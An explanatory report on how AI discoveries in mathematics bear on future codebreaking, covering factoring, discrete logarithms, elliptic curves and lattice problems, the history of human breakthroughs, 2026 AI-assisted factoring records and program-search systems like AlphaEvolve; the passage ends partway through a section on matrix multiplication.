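# AI discoveries in mathematics and algorithms as evidence about future codebreaking

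## Cryptographic hardness and the question for AI

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software by making certain calculations easy for whoever holds a secret key and impractical for everyone else. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptographic schemes without that key. For decades it was the work of a small community of mathematicians and engineers. During the 2020s AI systems began to produce new mathematics, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and proofs of famous conjectures, and in 2026 they found new attacks on cryptographic schemes. It is still unclear whether AI will break the schemes people depend on. The answer depends largely on how closely the problems behind those schemes resemble the problems AI has already solved.

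Cryptographers build systems from basic blocks called primitives. In symmetric cryptography, the sender and the receiver share one secret key. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key and keeps a matching one private, which lets strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone may tap. A web browser uses public-key methods to set up a shared key with a site, then encrypts the traffic with a fast symmetric cipher.

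Nobody has proved that any primitive in common use is hard to break. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Cryptographers rely instead on a record of failed attacks. Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) writes that confidence should come from systems withstanding rigorous scrutiny. But the record can mislead. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, got through the early rounds of a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute. In 2022, an attack broke it in an hour on an ordinary PC (AI Frontiers, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, 2026).

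### The four hard problems

The security of RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Multiplying the primes 53 and 61 gives 3,233 in one step. Recovering them from 3,233 by trial division means testing fifteen smaller primes before reaching 53. A cleverer method looks for two squares that differ by a multiple of the number. For example, 57² is 3,249, which exceeds 3,233 by 16, or 4², so 3,233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61. The general number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, is an elaborate way of finding such pairs of squares. A typical RSA key today contains a number of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

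A discrete logarithm is the exponent that turns one given element of a group into another. (A group is a set with an operation, such as multiplication, that one can always undo.) For example, the numbers 1 to 22 form a group under multiplication if we keep only remainders after division by 23. The first six powers of 5 in this group are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so the discrete logarithm of 8 to base 5 is 6. Two people can agree on a secret if each chooses a private exponent, publishes 5 raised to that exponent, and raises the other's published number to their own exponent. Both get the same number, which is their secret. An eavesdropper who could recover either exponent could compute the secret too.

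Remainders modulo a prime form a finite field, and relatives of the number field sieve work there. Elliptic curves provide a different group, whose elements are points. On the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with remainders modulo 17, a rule for adding points takes P = (5, 1) to 2P = (6, 3), 3P = (10, 6) and eventually 7P = (0, 6). An attacker who sees (5, 1) and (0, 6) has to find the 7. Nobody has found a counterpart of the sieves for well-chosen curves. The best general attacks take a number of steps close to the square root of the number of points, so a 256-bit curve gives roughly the same protection as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

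In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor and take discrete logarithms efficiently. No such machine exists yet, but the prospect set off a search for "post-quantum" replacements, and most of the leading ones rest on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, suggests picturing dots on graph paper, then trying to imagine the same thing in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Whole-number combinations of a few vectors reach every point in the grid, but a poor choice of vectors makes the short steps hard to find. For example, (11, 21) and (13, 26) are both long, but they generate a lattice whose shortest step is 5·(11, 21) − 4·(13, 26) = (3, 1). Finding the shortest step is easy in two dimensions but much harder in several hundred, because the running time of the best known general methods grows exponentially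 with the number of dimensions.

Learning with errors (LWE) turns the same difficulty into a way to encrypt. The attacker sees equations in unknowns s and t, with remainders modulo 17, some of them slightly wrong:

- 4s + 7t ≈ 14
- 9s + 2t ≈ 2
- 6s + 11t ≈ 5

The secret behind these equations is s = 3, t = 5, for which the exact values are 13, 3 and 5. (A few more equations would rule out every other pair.) School algebra would recover the secret at once if there were no errors, but each step of elimination multiplies and adds the errors until they swamp the answer, so the attacker has to search for a nearby lattice point instead. Most practical schemes use structured, or module, lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster but may also help an attacker.

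Symmetric ciphers are not based on a tidy problem of this kind. A toy cipher might work on four bits. It flips each message bit where the key has a 1, so the message 0110 and the key 1011 give 1101. It then replaces that result with its entry in a small table called an S-box, say 0111, shuffles the bits, and repeats these steps with another piece of key. AES, the standard since 2001, does something similar to 128 bits at a time for 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key.

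Attacking AES takes far more computation with each added round. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models attack cryptographic schemes, reports that the best known attacks on AES cut down to five, six and seven rounds take roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations.

### Counting the cost of an attack

A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2^n operations. AES with a 128-bit key is designed to provide 128 bits of security, which matches the work needed to try every key. The scale is logarithmic, so an attack that runs twice as fast removes one bit, and a thousandfold speed-up removes about ten. The best published attack on full AES-128 takes about 2^126 operations and is not a practical concern. But cryptographers do consider a scheme broken in theory if it was designed for 128 bits and someone describes an attack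 that takes 2^90 operations, even though no one could run it.

Those are concrete costs, meaning the number of operations at the key sizes people use. Asymptotic cost describes how an attack's cost grows as keys get longer, with constant factors ignored. For factoring and discrete logarithms the usual shorthand is L-notation:

L_N[a, c] = exp((c + o(1)) (ln N)^a (ln ln N)^(1−a))

Here N is the number to factor (or the size of the group), c is a positive constant, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as N grows. Since ln N is proportional to the length of the key, a largely determines how fast the attacker's work grows as the key gets longer. At a = 0 the expression is about (ln N)^c, which is polynomial in the key length, so lengthening the key adds little to the attacker's work. At a = 1 it is N^c, which is fully exponential. For values in between it is subexponential, meaning it grows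 faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential function. The table sets o(1) to zero for convenience, so its figures show relative rather than actual amounts of work.

| a | Growth | Factoring method | 1,024-bit N | 2,048-bit N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | polynomial | none known on ordinary computers; c = 3 for illustration | 2^28 | 2^31 |
| 1/3 | subexponential | general number field sieve, c ≈ 1.92 | 2^87 | 2^117 |
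| 1/2 | subexponential | quadratic sieve, c = 1 | 2^98 | 2^146 |
| 1 | exponential | trial division, c = 1/2 | 2^512 | 2^1,024 |

The constant c is inside the exponential, so a large c can outweigh the benefit of a small a. In November 2026 Google Research posted a factoring algorithm found by its AI system Cogentic, with a proof that it reaches a = 1/3. This was a theoretical advance, because the number field sieve reaches the same class only on unproved assumptions. But the new algorithm's constant is 105, according to Yang (2026), in *Google Research releases six mathematics papers completed by AI*. With that constant, the formula gives roughly 2^6,400 operations for a 2,048-bit number, far more than trial division needs. Algorithms that are faster only for inputs too large to matter in practice are called galactic algorithms. The Cogentic papers still fed a rumour that AI had cracked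 RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported a correction from Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the company Ledger, who said the result gave no faster attack and no reason to change key lengths.

### Four kinds of advance

A headline about AI and codebreaking may refer to any of four rather different events.

The mildest case is a faster implementation of a known method. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number without changing the formula for the sieve. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that the work consisted of coordinating computing capacity.

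A constant-factor gain improves the method itself by the same ratio at every size. Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on old 1,024-bit RSA keys more efficient. *Four billion queries for one forgery* (Antipov, 2026) puts the saving in computation at 3.5-fold, a little under two bits. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

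With a better exponent, the attacker's advantage grows with the key size. Moving from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve lowered a from 1/2 to 1/3, which in the table reduces the attacker's work by a factor of about 2^11 at 1,024 bits and 2^29 at 2,048. But such an advance can be purely asymptotic. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes an AI-found quantum algorithm that solves structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly above polynomial. Its constants are apparently so large that it would be impractical even on a quantum computer able to run Shor's algorithm.

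Finally, an attacker may break one scheme by exploiting its particular structure, without affecting related schemes. This happened to SIKE and to HAWK, a lattice signature scheme in a later NIST contest. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that weakens HAWK. The attack still takes exponential time, but Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, explains that it roughly halves the bits of security. For a scheme rated at 128 bits, that would divide the attacker's work by 2^64. Doubling the key size would repair HAWK in principle, but it would remove the efficiency that was the reason to use the scheme. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report. The attack does not affect the related scheme Falcon, which rests on a different problem.

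### The two positions

The search-and-check view, as one might call it, holds that AI discovers things where a computer can generate candidates with little compute and score them immediately. The model case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs against an automatic score. The central problems of cryptanalysis offer much less feedback to guide a search. A factoring method with one wrong step usually factors nothing, so there is no partial score to improve on. And a claim about an exponent covers all key sizes, so no finite run can settle it. Fluri and colleagues similarly distinguish practical attacks, which can be verified by running them, from theoretical attacks of very high complexity, which still need somebody to check the argument.

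That checking is laborious. In the summer of 2026, for example, four researchers proposed an attack that could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four number-theoretic assumptions held. Saarinen (2026) describes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* spending two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts building the attack with AI models. When the dimension doubled from 8 to 16, a quantity that governs how many guesses the attack needs rose from 242 to 87,330, and Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions. Olejnik similarly reports from experience in *AI grinding* that attack ideas come easily with AI and the hard part is getting rid of the bad ones.

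Cook (2026) also argues in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that an attack on encryption needs a new idea, and that finding one takes more creativity than confirming an old one. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, does not break any encryption, because nearly everyone already believed it was true.

The rival position, the carry-over view, is that the abilities behind AI's mathematics will also work on number theory and lattices. AI Frontiers argues this from how models are trained. An attack either recovers the key or fails, which is the signal that reinforcement learning (training by reward) requires, and developers can weaken a cipher to suit the current model, then raise the difficulty. Models that pursue every lead could also multiply the research effort many times over. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, and perhaps a few hundred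 people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography.

Green gives the best evidence for this side, which is that the HAWK attack contained no fundamentally new mathematics and instead applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green also points out that public-key cryptography depends on a handful of conveniently structured problems, and that too few people have studied even the older ones to be certain no good attacks remain. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers behind the failed HAWK attack, told a NIST forum that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Ben-Sasson thinks lattices are especially exposed because their points form patterns and AI is good at patterns. Ben-Sasson recommends schemes built on hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints, but has an interest in that advice as the head of a company built on a hash-based proof system.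 "Good at patterns" is also a loose argument.

Both sides appeal to checking but mean different things by it. A key recovered from a shrunken cipher is easy to verify, but a claim that the method scales to full size often isn't. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the skill models acquire by recovering such keys will help them show that a method scales. The attack on HAWK weakens Cook's argument, because it did serious damage by combining existing techniques. It is much weaker evidence about factoring, because HAWK dates only from 2022, while people have been attacking RSA since the 1970s.

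There is more agreement about ciphers. Cook distinguishes mathematics from "muddle", the deliberate mess inside AES and hash functions, and expects little danger to cryptography that relies on muddle. Green agrees, at least until AI shows deeper intuition than it has so far. Cook also sees no reason to think lattices are immune to new mathematics, which concedes a good deal to the other side.

### Observations that would favour each view

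If the search-and-check view is right, AI's results in cryptography should come mostly in implementations, constant factors and new schemes whose attacks can run on available machines. AI should not improve on the exponents people have already reached for factoring, elliptic-curve logarithms and unstructured LWE. Strong models might prove old bounds without finding faster methods, as Cogentic did for factoring. Systems that do well with an automatic score should do markedly worse without one.

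The carry-over view predicts that those exponents will fall. The clearest sign would be a factoring method with *a* below 1/3, provided its constants were tolerable and its running times followed the formula at every size a computer can reach. A general attack on well-chosen elliptic curves that runs faster than square-root time would also be a clear sign. It would be weaker evidence if AI broke schemes from 2022 this year and, a few years later, problems that researchers had studied for thirty years, but it would then be hard to maintain that only neglected targets are at risk.

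Some news fits either view, such as a larger factoring record set with more machines. A break of another recent contest entry would be only weak evidence. The absence of published breaks is also weak evidence, because Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI have jointly disclosed that they found weaknesses in deployed cryptography and have withheld the details from the public.

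## Human breakthroughs in factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice algorithms

People have worked on these problems for decades, in some cases for centuries. The dates of their successes give a rough estimate of how often someone finds a new idea that slows the growth of an attacker's work as keys get longer, rather than a better way to run an old idea.

### Factoring

Most modern factoring methods go back to a suggestion that Maurice Kraitchik made in the 1920s. Instead of hoping to hit on a suitable pair of squares directly, one can assemble it from pieces. Take N = 1,817. Three of the squares just above it exceed it by these amounts:

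- 43² − 1,817 = 32 = 2⁵
- 44² − 1,817 = 119 = 7 · 17
- 47² − 1,817 = 392 = 2³ · 7²

None of these is a square, but 32 × 392 = 2⁸ · 7² = 112². The corresponding product, 43 × 47 = 2,021, leaves a remainder of 204 when divided by 1,817. The difference between 204² and 112² is therefore a multiple of 1,817, so 1,817 divides (204 − 112)(204 + 112) = 92 × 316. The greatest common divisor of 92 and 1,817 is 23, that of 316 and 1,817 is 79, and 23 × 79 = 1,817.

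The useful values, 32 and 392, are smooth, meaning they have only small prime factors. Once an attacker's smooth values outnumber the small primes, linear algebra always finds a subset whose product is a square. The hard part is finding enough smooth values, and smaller numbers are more often smooth.

Michael Morrison and John Brillhart made this practical with the continued fraction method, which they used in 1970 to factor the 39-digit number 2^128 + 1 and published in 1975. The continued fraction of √N supplies squares whose remainders are about as large as √N, so they have about half as many digits as N. Morrison and Brillhart tested each remainder by dividing it by every small prime. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve of 1981 removed most of that division. If 7 divides x² − N at x = 47, it also divides the values at x = 54, 61 and every seventh number after that, so a computer can mark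 the values divisible by each prime in one pass, much as Eratosthenes did to find primes.

Replacing trial division with a sieve lowered the constant c from √2 to 1 and left *a* at 1/2. A number near X is smooth (has no prime factor above B) with probability about u^(−u), where u = ln X / ln B. If X is near √N and B = L_N[1/2, b], that probability is L_N[1/2, −1/(4b)]. The attacker needs about B smooth values, so has to examine L_N[1/2, b + 1/(4b)] candidates. Trial division multiplies the work by B again, so c is 2b + 1/(4b), which has a minimum of √2. With a sieve the work per candidate is negligible, so c is b + 1/(4b), which has a minimum of 1. For a 1,024-bit number, the estimate drops from about 2^139 operations to 2^98.

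Lowering *a* requires finding smooth numbers among smaller candidates. By the same calculation, candidates of size L_N[s] give a running time with *a* = s/2. Candidates near √N have s = 1, so *a* = 1/2. In 1988 John Pollard circulated a letter describing a way to reduce s to 2/3, and therefore *a* to 1/3, when N has a special form. By 1993 Joe Buhler, Hendrik Lenstra, Pomerance and others had extended the method to all N as the general number field sieve.

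The method starts from a polynomial f with a known root m modulo N. For many pairs of whole numbers (r, s), it checks whether two fairly small values, r − sm and one computed from f, are both smooth. Each success gives a relation between ordinary integers and a larger number system that contains a root of f. Combining the relations produces the two squares. *Factorization of RSA-130*, a 1996 announcement, describes choosing a polynomial of degree five from 14 candidates. Factoring this 130-digit number took a fraction of the computer time that the quadratic sieve had used on a 129-digit number two years earlier, although the quadratic sieve is still faster on small numbers.

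Modern hardware gives another measure of how much the new exponent helped. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a version of the quadratic sieve for graphics processors (GPUs), factors a 100-digit challenge number in 51 seconds. The largest challenge number on its list has 155 digits (512 bits), and the number field sieve factored it in 1999.

Don Coppersmith reduced the constant from 1.92 to 1.90 in 1993, and nobody has since published a factoring method with a lower *a*. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation by 25 November that either OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time method. Proved bounds have improved more than practical methods. Rousseau's *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (2026) improved the best proved bound for algorithms that use no randomness, though the new bound is still weaker than the sieve's heuristic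 one.

### Discrete logarithms in finite fields

Kraitchik's approach also works for logarithms, where it goes by the name of index calculus. Suppose an attacker wants the exponent that turns 2 into 31 modulo 83. Powers of 2 repeat every 82 steps, so exponents count modulo 82. Two of the powers happen to be smooth:

- 2⁷ leaves 45 = 3² · 5
- 2¹⁷ leaves 15 = 3 · 5

Dividing one by the other shows that 3 is 2 to the power 7 − 17 = −10, or 72 modulo 82. Next the attacker multiplies 31 by powers of 2 until the result is smooth. 31 · 2⁴ leaves a remainder of 81 = 3⁴, so the logarithm of 31 is 4 · 72 − 4 = 284, or 38 modulo 82. Leonard Adleman showed in 1979 that the method runs with *a* = 1/2.

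In 1984, four years before Pollard's letter, Coppersmith reached *a* = 1/3, but only in fields with 2^n elements. The elements of such a field are polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1, and a smooth polynomial is one that splits into factors of low degree. Coppersmith arranged the relations so that the polynomials to be split had degree around n^(2/3) instead of n. In 1993 Daniel Gordon was the first to reach *a* = 1/3 for remainders modulo a large prime, by adapting the number field sieve.

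For fields of small characteristic, those in which adding 1 to itself a few times gives 0, the exponent *a* then stayed the same until February 2013, when Antoine Joux lowered it to 1/4. That June, Joux, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm, published in 2014, which is asymptotically faster than any algorithm with a positive *a*.

The new algorithms use an identity from a first algebra course. In a field with q elements, X^q − X is the product of X − c over every element c. With q = 3, for instance, X³ − X = X(X − 1)(X − 2). Substituting other expressions for X gives relations in which one side is already split into small factors, so the attacker no longer depends on luck for that side. The discrete logarithm record for fields with 2^n elements rose from 613 bits in 2005 to 6,168 bits in May 2013. In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung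 and Jens Zumbrägel showed that a scheme built on a curve over such a field offered only about 59 bits of security instead of the intended 128.

Prime fields have no comparable identity, and their *a* is still 1/3. In practice, computing discrete logarithms in them remains close to factoring in difficulty. Cook (2019) reports in *New RSA factoring challenge solved* that one team factored the 795-bit number RSA-240 and computed a discrete logarithm in the same project, using about 4,000 core-years in all.

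### Elliptic curves

Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985. Part of the attraction was that index calculus does not work on them, because points on a curve do not break up into "small" points the way integers break up into small primes.

The general attack that remains is Pollard's rho method of 1978. To write Q as a multiple of P, an attacker takes a pseudo-random walk through points of the form rP + sQ, keeping track of r and s, until a point repeats. On the toy curve used earlier, with P = (5, 1) and Q = (0, 6), both 2P + 3Q and 16P + Q are the point (3, 1). So 2Q = 14P, and because the group has an odd number of elements (19), Q = 7P. A walk through n points first repeats after about √n steps, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd probably share a birthday. Later work spread the walk over many machines and saved a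 factor of about √2 by treating a point and its negative as one.

Much better attacks are known only for special curves. In 1991 Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone used the Weil pairing, a tool from algebraic geometry, to turn a logarithm on a curve into one in a finite field (the MOV attack). For supersingular curves, that field is small enough for index calculus to help, but for a typical curve it is far too large. Later in the decade three teams independently broke anomalous curves, which have exactly p points when the arithmetic is modulo p. On those curves a technique from p-adic numbers turns the logarithm into a simple division. The toy curve has 19 points modulo 17, so this attack doesn't work on it. Designers now check for both weaknesses.

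In the forty years since Koblitz and Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography, no one has improved on the square-root running time for computing discrete logarithms on ordinary curves over prime fields, leaving aside the 2026 asymptotic results from complexity theory. No other problem discussed here has gone as long without an improvement.

### Lattices

Lattice algorithms developed more gradually. The basic operation is to subtract multiples of one vector from another until both are short. With the vectors from the earlier example, (13, 26) − (11, 21) = (2, 5), then (11, 21) − 4·(2, 5) = (3, 1), and (2, 5) − (3, 1) = (−1, 4), which leaves the short pair (3, 1) and (−1, 4). In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published LLL, an algorithm that extends this to any number of dimensions and runs in polynomial time. However, the vector it finds may be longer than the shortest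 one by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. They designed LLL for factoring polynomials, but cryptanalysts soon used it against most of the knapsack schemes, early rivals of RSA.

Claus-Peter Schnorr's work from 1987 onwards led to BKZ, which improves a lattice basis by finding the exact shortest vector within each of a series of overlapping blocks. Larger blocks give better results but require much more computation. The difficulty of attacking a lattice scheme therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to find shortest vectors in a few hundred dimensions.

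Until 2001 the best methods for finding a shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice took time 2^(O(n log n)). Miklós Ajtai, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar then introduced sieving, which reduced the time to 2^(O(n)). A lattice sieve starts with a huge list of long vectors, looks for pairs whose difference is shorter, and repeats the process with those differences. In 2008 Phong Nguyen and Thomas Vidick estimated that the list must contain about (4/3)^(n/2), or 2^(0.208n), vectors. Comparing every pair takes about the square of that number of steps, or 2^(0.415n).

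The next gains came from methods for finding similar items in large databases. These methods sort items into buckets so that near neighbours usually land together and most comparisons become unnecessary. Thijs Laarhoven and others applied them to lattice sieving, and by 2016 the exponent had fallen to 0.292. For a block of 400 dimensions, this lowers the estimate from 2^166 to 2^117, ignoring lower-order terms. Elena Kirshanova and Laarhoven proved in 2021 that this kind of neighbour search cannot do better, so going below 0.292 would take another idea. These figures assume that the vectors in the list behave like random directions. *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (Hhan, 2026) gives a larger exponent of 0.5.

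Some apparent breakthroughs turned out to be wrong. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters, which alarmed lattice cryptographers. Within eight days Hongxun Wu and Vidick had independently found an error in one step, which Chen could not repair. A similar scare in 2026 also ended quickly. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had shown that Simon's algorithm cannot work, however its analysis is repaired. No quantum computer was large enough to run either algorithm, so researchers could test the claims only by checking the arguments.

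Classical algorithms for LWE can be just as hard to analyze correctly. The Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm, from the early 2000s, needs fewer subtractions than ordinary elimination, so the errors build up less. It searches a very large set of equations for pairs that agree on a block of coefficients, then removes the whole block with one subtraction. Paul Kirchner and Pierre-Alain Fouque claimed in 2015 that a tuned version solves LWE with small errors in slightly subexponential time, according to *Wagner's Algorithm Provably Runs in Subexponential Time for SIS∞* (Ducas, Engelberts and Loyer, 2025). Gottfried Herold, Kirshanova and Alexander May found an error in the proof in 2018, according to slides by Ducas and colleagues. In the 2025 paper, Ducas, Engelberts and Loyer proved a subexponential bound for the related problem of finding small coefficients that make a combination of random vectors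 equal zero.

In September 2026, Han, Gao and Hu proved a subexponential time bound for LWE itself in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*. Their algorithm takes time and memory 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) and needs only slightly more than n equations. It tells LWE equations apart from random ones, which is enough to count as an attack. The algorithm builds on the 2025 sampler and other human work, and the abstract does not mention AI.

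This result is less threatening than the word "subexponential" suggests, because in practice the exponent still grows almost in proportion to n. Going from 512 unknowns to a million raises ln ln n only from about 1.8 to 2.6. The proof also requires each equation to have independent random coefficients. Han, Gao and Hu say it does not directly apply to ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing on keys, which uses a structured lattice.

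### Factoring records and AI coding agents

People kept factoring larger numbers even though the exponents in the algorithms' running times did not improve. In February 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports that the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for linear algebra. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) explains that researchers use such computations to recommend key lengths.

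Two larger numbers were factored in September 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition produced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises the technical account that Lu published on 9 September. Lu ran the number field sieve with CADO-NFS, the same open-source software as in 2020, after moving the heavy stages onto GPUs. Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune parameters and organise the runs. Sieving took 3,813 of about 4,900 GPU-days, and the final matrix had 656 million rows. Lu put the total cost at around $414,000, estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than in earlier public work, and stressed that there was no new mathematical attack. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*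 had at first reported instead that Lu had apparently used no AI and had presumably tried primes at random.

Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, with Claude on 19 September. He published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

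Gains of this kind don't change the sieve's growth rate, and the two 2026 records allow a rough check. The sieve's formula predicts that factoring an 896-bit number should take about 2.6 times as much work as factoring an 862-bit one. The reported GPU time was about 2.2 times as high, which is close, given that the hardware and software differed. Before Lu's method was public, Thomé, who had worked on the 2020 record, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much work as RSA-250. The formula also gives 2.6 for the increase from RSA-250 to RSA-260.

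The savings still matter for old 1,024-bit keys. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or some 900 GPU-years with Weis's setup, which is within reach of an organisation with a large data centre. A 2,048-bit number needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times the work of RSA-896, which matches the figure on the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). Reducing that to the work of RSA-896 would take more than ten tenfold savings like Lu's. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also puts RSA-2048 out of reach of ordinary computers.

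### What the human record can predict

The table lists the main changes in growth rate and where the key idea came from.

| Problem | Date | Growth of the attacker's work | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 1975 | *a* = 1/2 | continued fractions |
| Factoring | 1988–93 | *a* = 1/3 | algebraic number theory |
| Logarithms, prime fields | 1979 | *a* = 1/2 | factoring methods |
| Logarithms, prime fields | 1993 | *a* = 1/3 | factoring methods |
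| Logarithms, small characteristic | 1984 | *a* = 1/3 | polynomial arithmetic |
| Logarithms, small characteristic | 2013 | *a* = 1/4, then quasi-polynomial | the identity for X^q − X |
| Ordinary elliptic curves | 1985–2025 | no change, *a* = 1 | none |
| Shortest lattice vector | 2001 | 2^(O(n log n)) to 2^(O(n)) | randomised sieving |
| Shortest lattice vector | 2008–16 | 2^(0.415n) to 2^(0.292n) | database search |

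Most deployed public-key cryptography relies on the three older problems: factoring (since 1977), logarithms in prime fields (since 1977) and logarithms on ordinary elliptic curves (since 1985). Up to the start of 2026, that makes 139 problem-years with three changes in *a*, or about one every 46 years per problem. All three changes came by 1993. There were none in the following 99 problem-years, which would be unlikely if the years were independent and the rate were much above 3% a year for each problem. The years are not independent, because the same idea worked for both factoring and logarithms, so the true uncertainty is wider.

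Discrete logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic show that a long period without progress does not mean a problem is safe. The exponent in the best algorithm's running time stayed at 1/3 for 29 years and then changed twice in about four months.

Factoring records are a smoother measure of progress. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Computing power had grown ten-thousandfold in the same period, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress was due to hardware. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, a revision of the same data, notes that people were deliberately trying to factor longer numbers, so the trend reflects fairly steady effort. The pace later slowed, with the record rising from 232 digits in December 2009 to 250 in February 2020, under two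 digits a year. The AI-assisted jump to 270 digits brings the average since 2020 to about three digits a year, still below the old trend.

Grace found that algorithms generally improve in small steps along a fairly smooth curve, which fits these records but not the exponents in the running times. The trend in record digits can help someone decide when to retire 1,024-bit keys, but it is almost no help in predicting when an idea like Joux's will arrive.

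Human history is a limited guide in other ways. Grace warns that algorithms attract attention partly because they have improved quickly, which biases any sample. The published record also omits secret work. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers, in 1974, about sixteen years before academics published it. By 2026, progress no longer comes only from humans, even in lattice theory. Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* describes a series of AI-related results on the closest vector problem, each surpassing the last.

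The largest uncertainty is how the rate of discovery depends on research effort. Grace expected advanced AI to be more productive than human researchers and to attract far more investment, so she did not treat past rates as strong evidence about the future. If discoveries rose in proportion to effort, ten times the research would shorten a 46-year wait to less than five years. Nobody knows whether they do, and decades of additional work on elliptic curves have not changed the exponent.

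The right-hand column of the table gives more support to the carry-over view. Most of these advances came from applying existing mathematics from another field, sometimes a century or more old, to a known problem. A model trained extensively on the literature of both fields might find such a connection sooner than a specialist in one. But finding the connection was only part of the work. After Pollard saw how to use number fields, a nineteenth-century invention, for factoring, several of the best number theorists still took about five years to make the method work for every number.

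## Program search: AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The first widely reported AI discoveries came from automated search, unlike the human advances in factoring and discrete logarithms. Between 2022 and 2025 Google DeepMind built three systems, AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, that generate large numbers of candidates, score each one automatically and build on the best. This is called program search when the candidates are programs. Two of the systems worked on matrix multiplication. This allows a useful comparison, because theorists had worked on the same problem for half a century and, like cryptanalysts, measured their progress with an exponent.

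### Strassen's seven products

Suppose we want to multiply a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) by one with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The four entries of the answer are ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight were necessary, according to Quanta Magazine (2021), and found instead that seven are enough:

- M₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
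- M₂ = (c + d)e
- M₃ = a(f − h)
- M₄ = d(g − e)
- M₅ = (a + b)h
- M₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- M₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ and M₃ + M₅. The bottom row is M₂ + M₄ and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆.

This does not help with single numbers, since it saves one multiplication but adds more than a dozen additions. But the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix splits into four 512 × 512 blocks, and each block splits again. After ten levels, the method has used 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) multiplications instead of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion). For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications is n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The additions do not affect the exponent.

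The same argument works for any small scheme that never swaps the order of two factors. A scheme that multiplies m × m matrices with r products gives an exponent of log r / log m. Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach.

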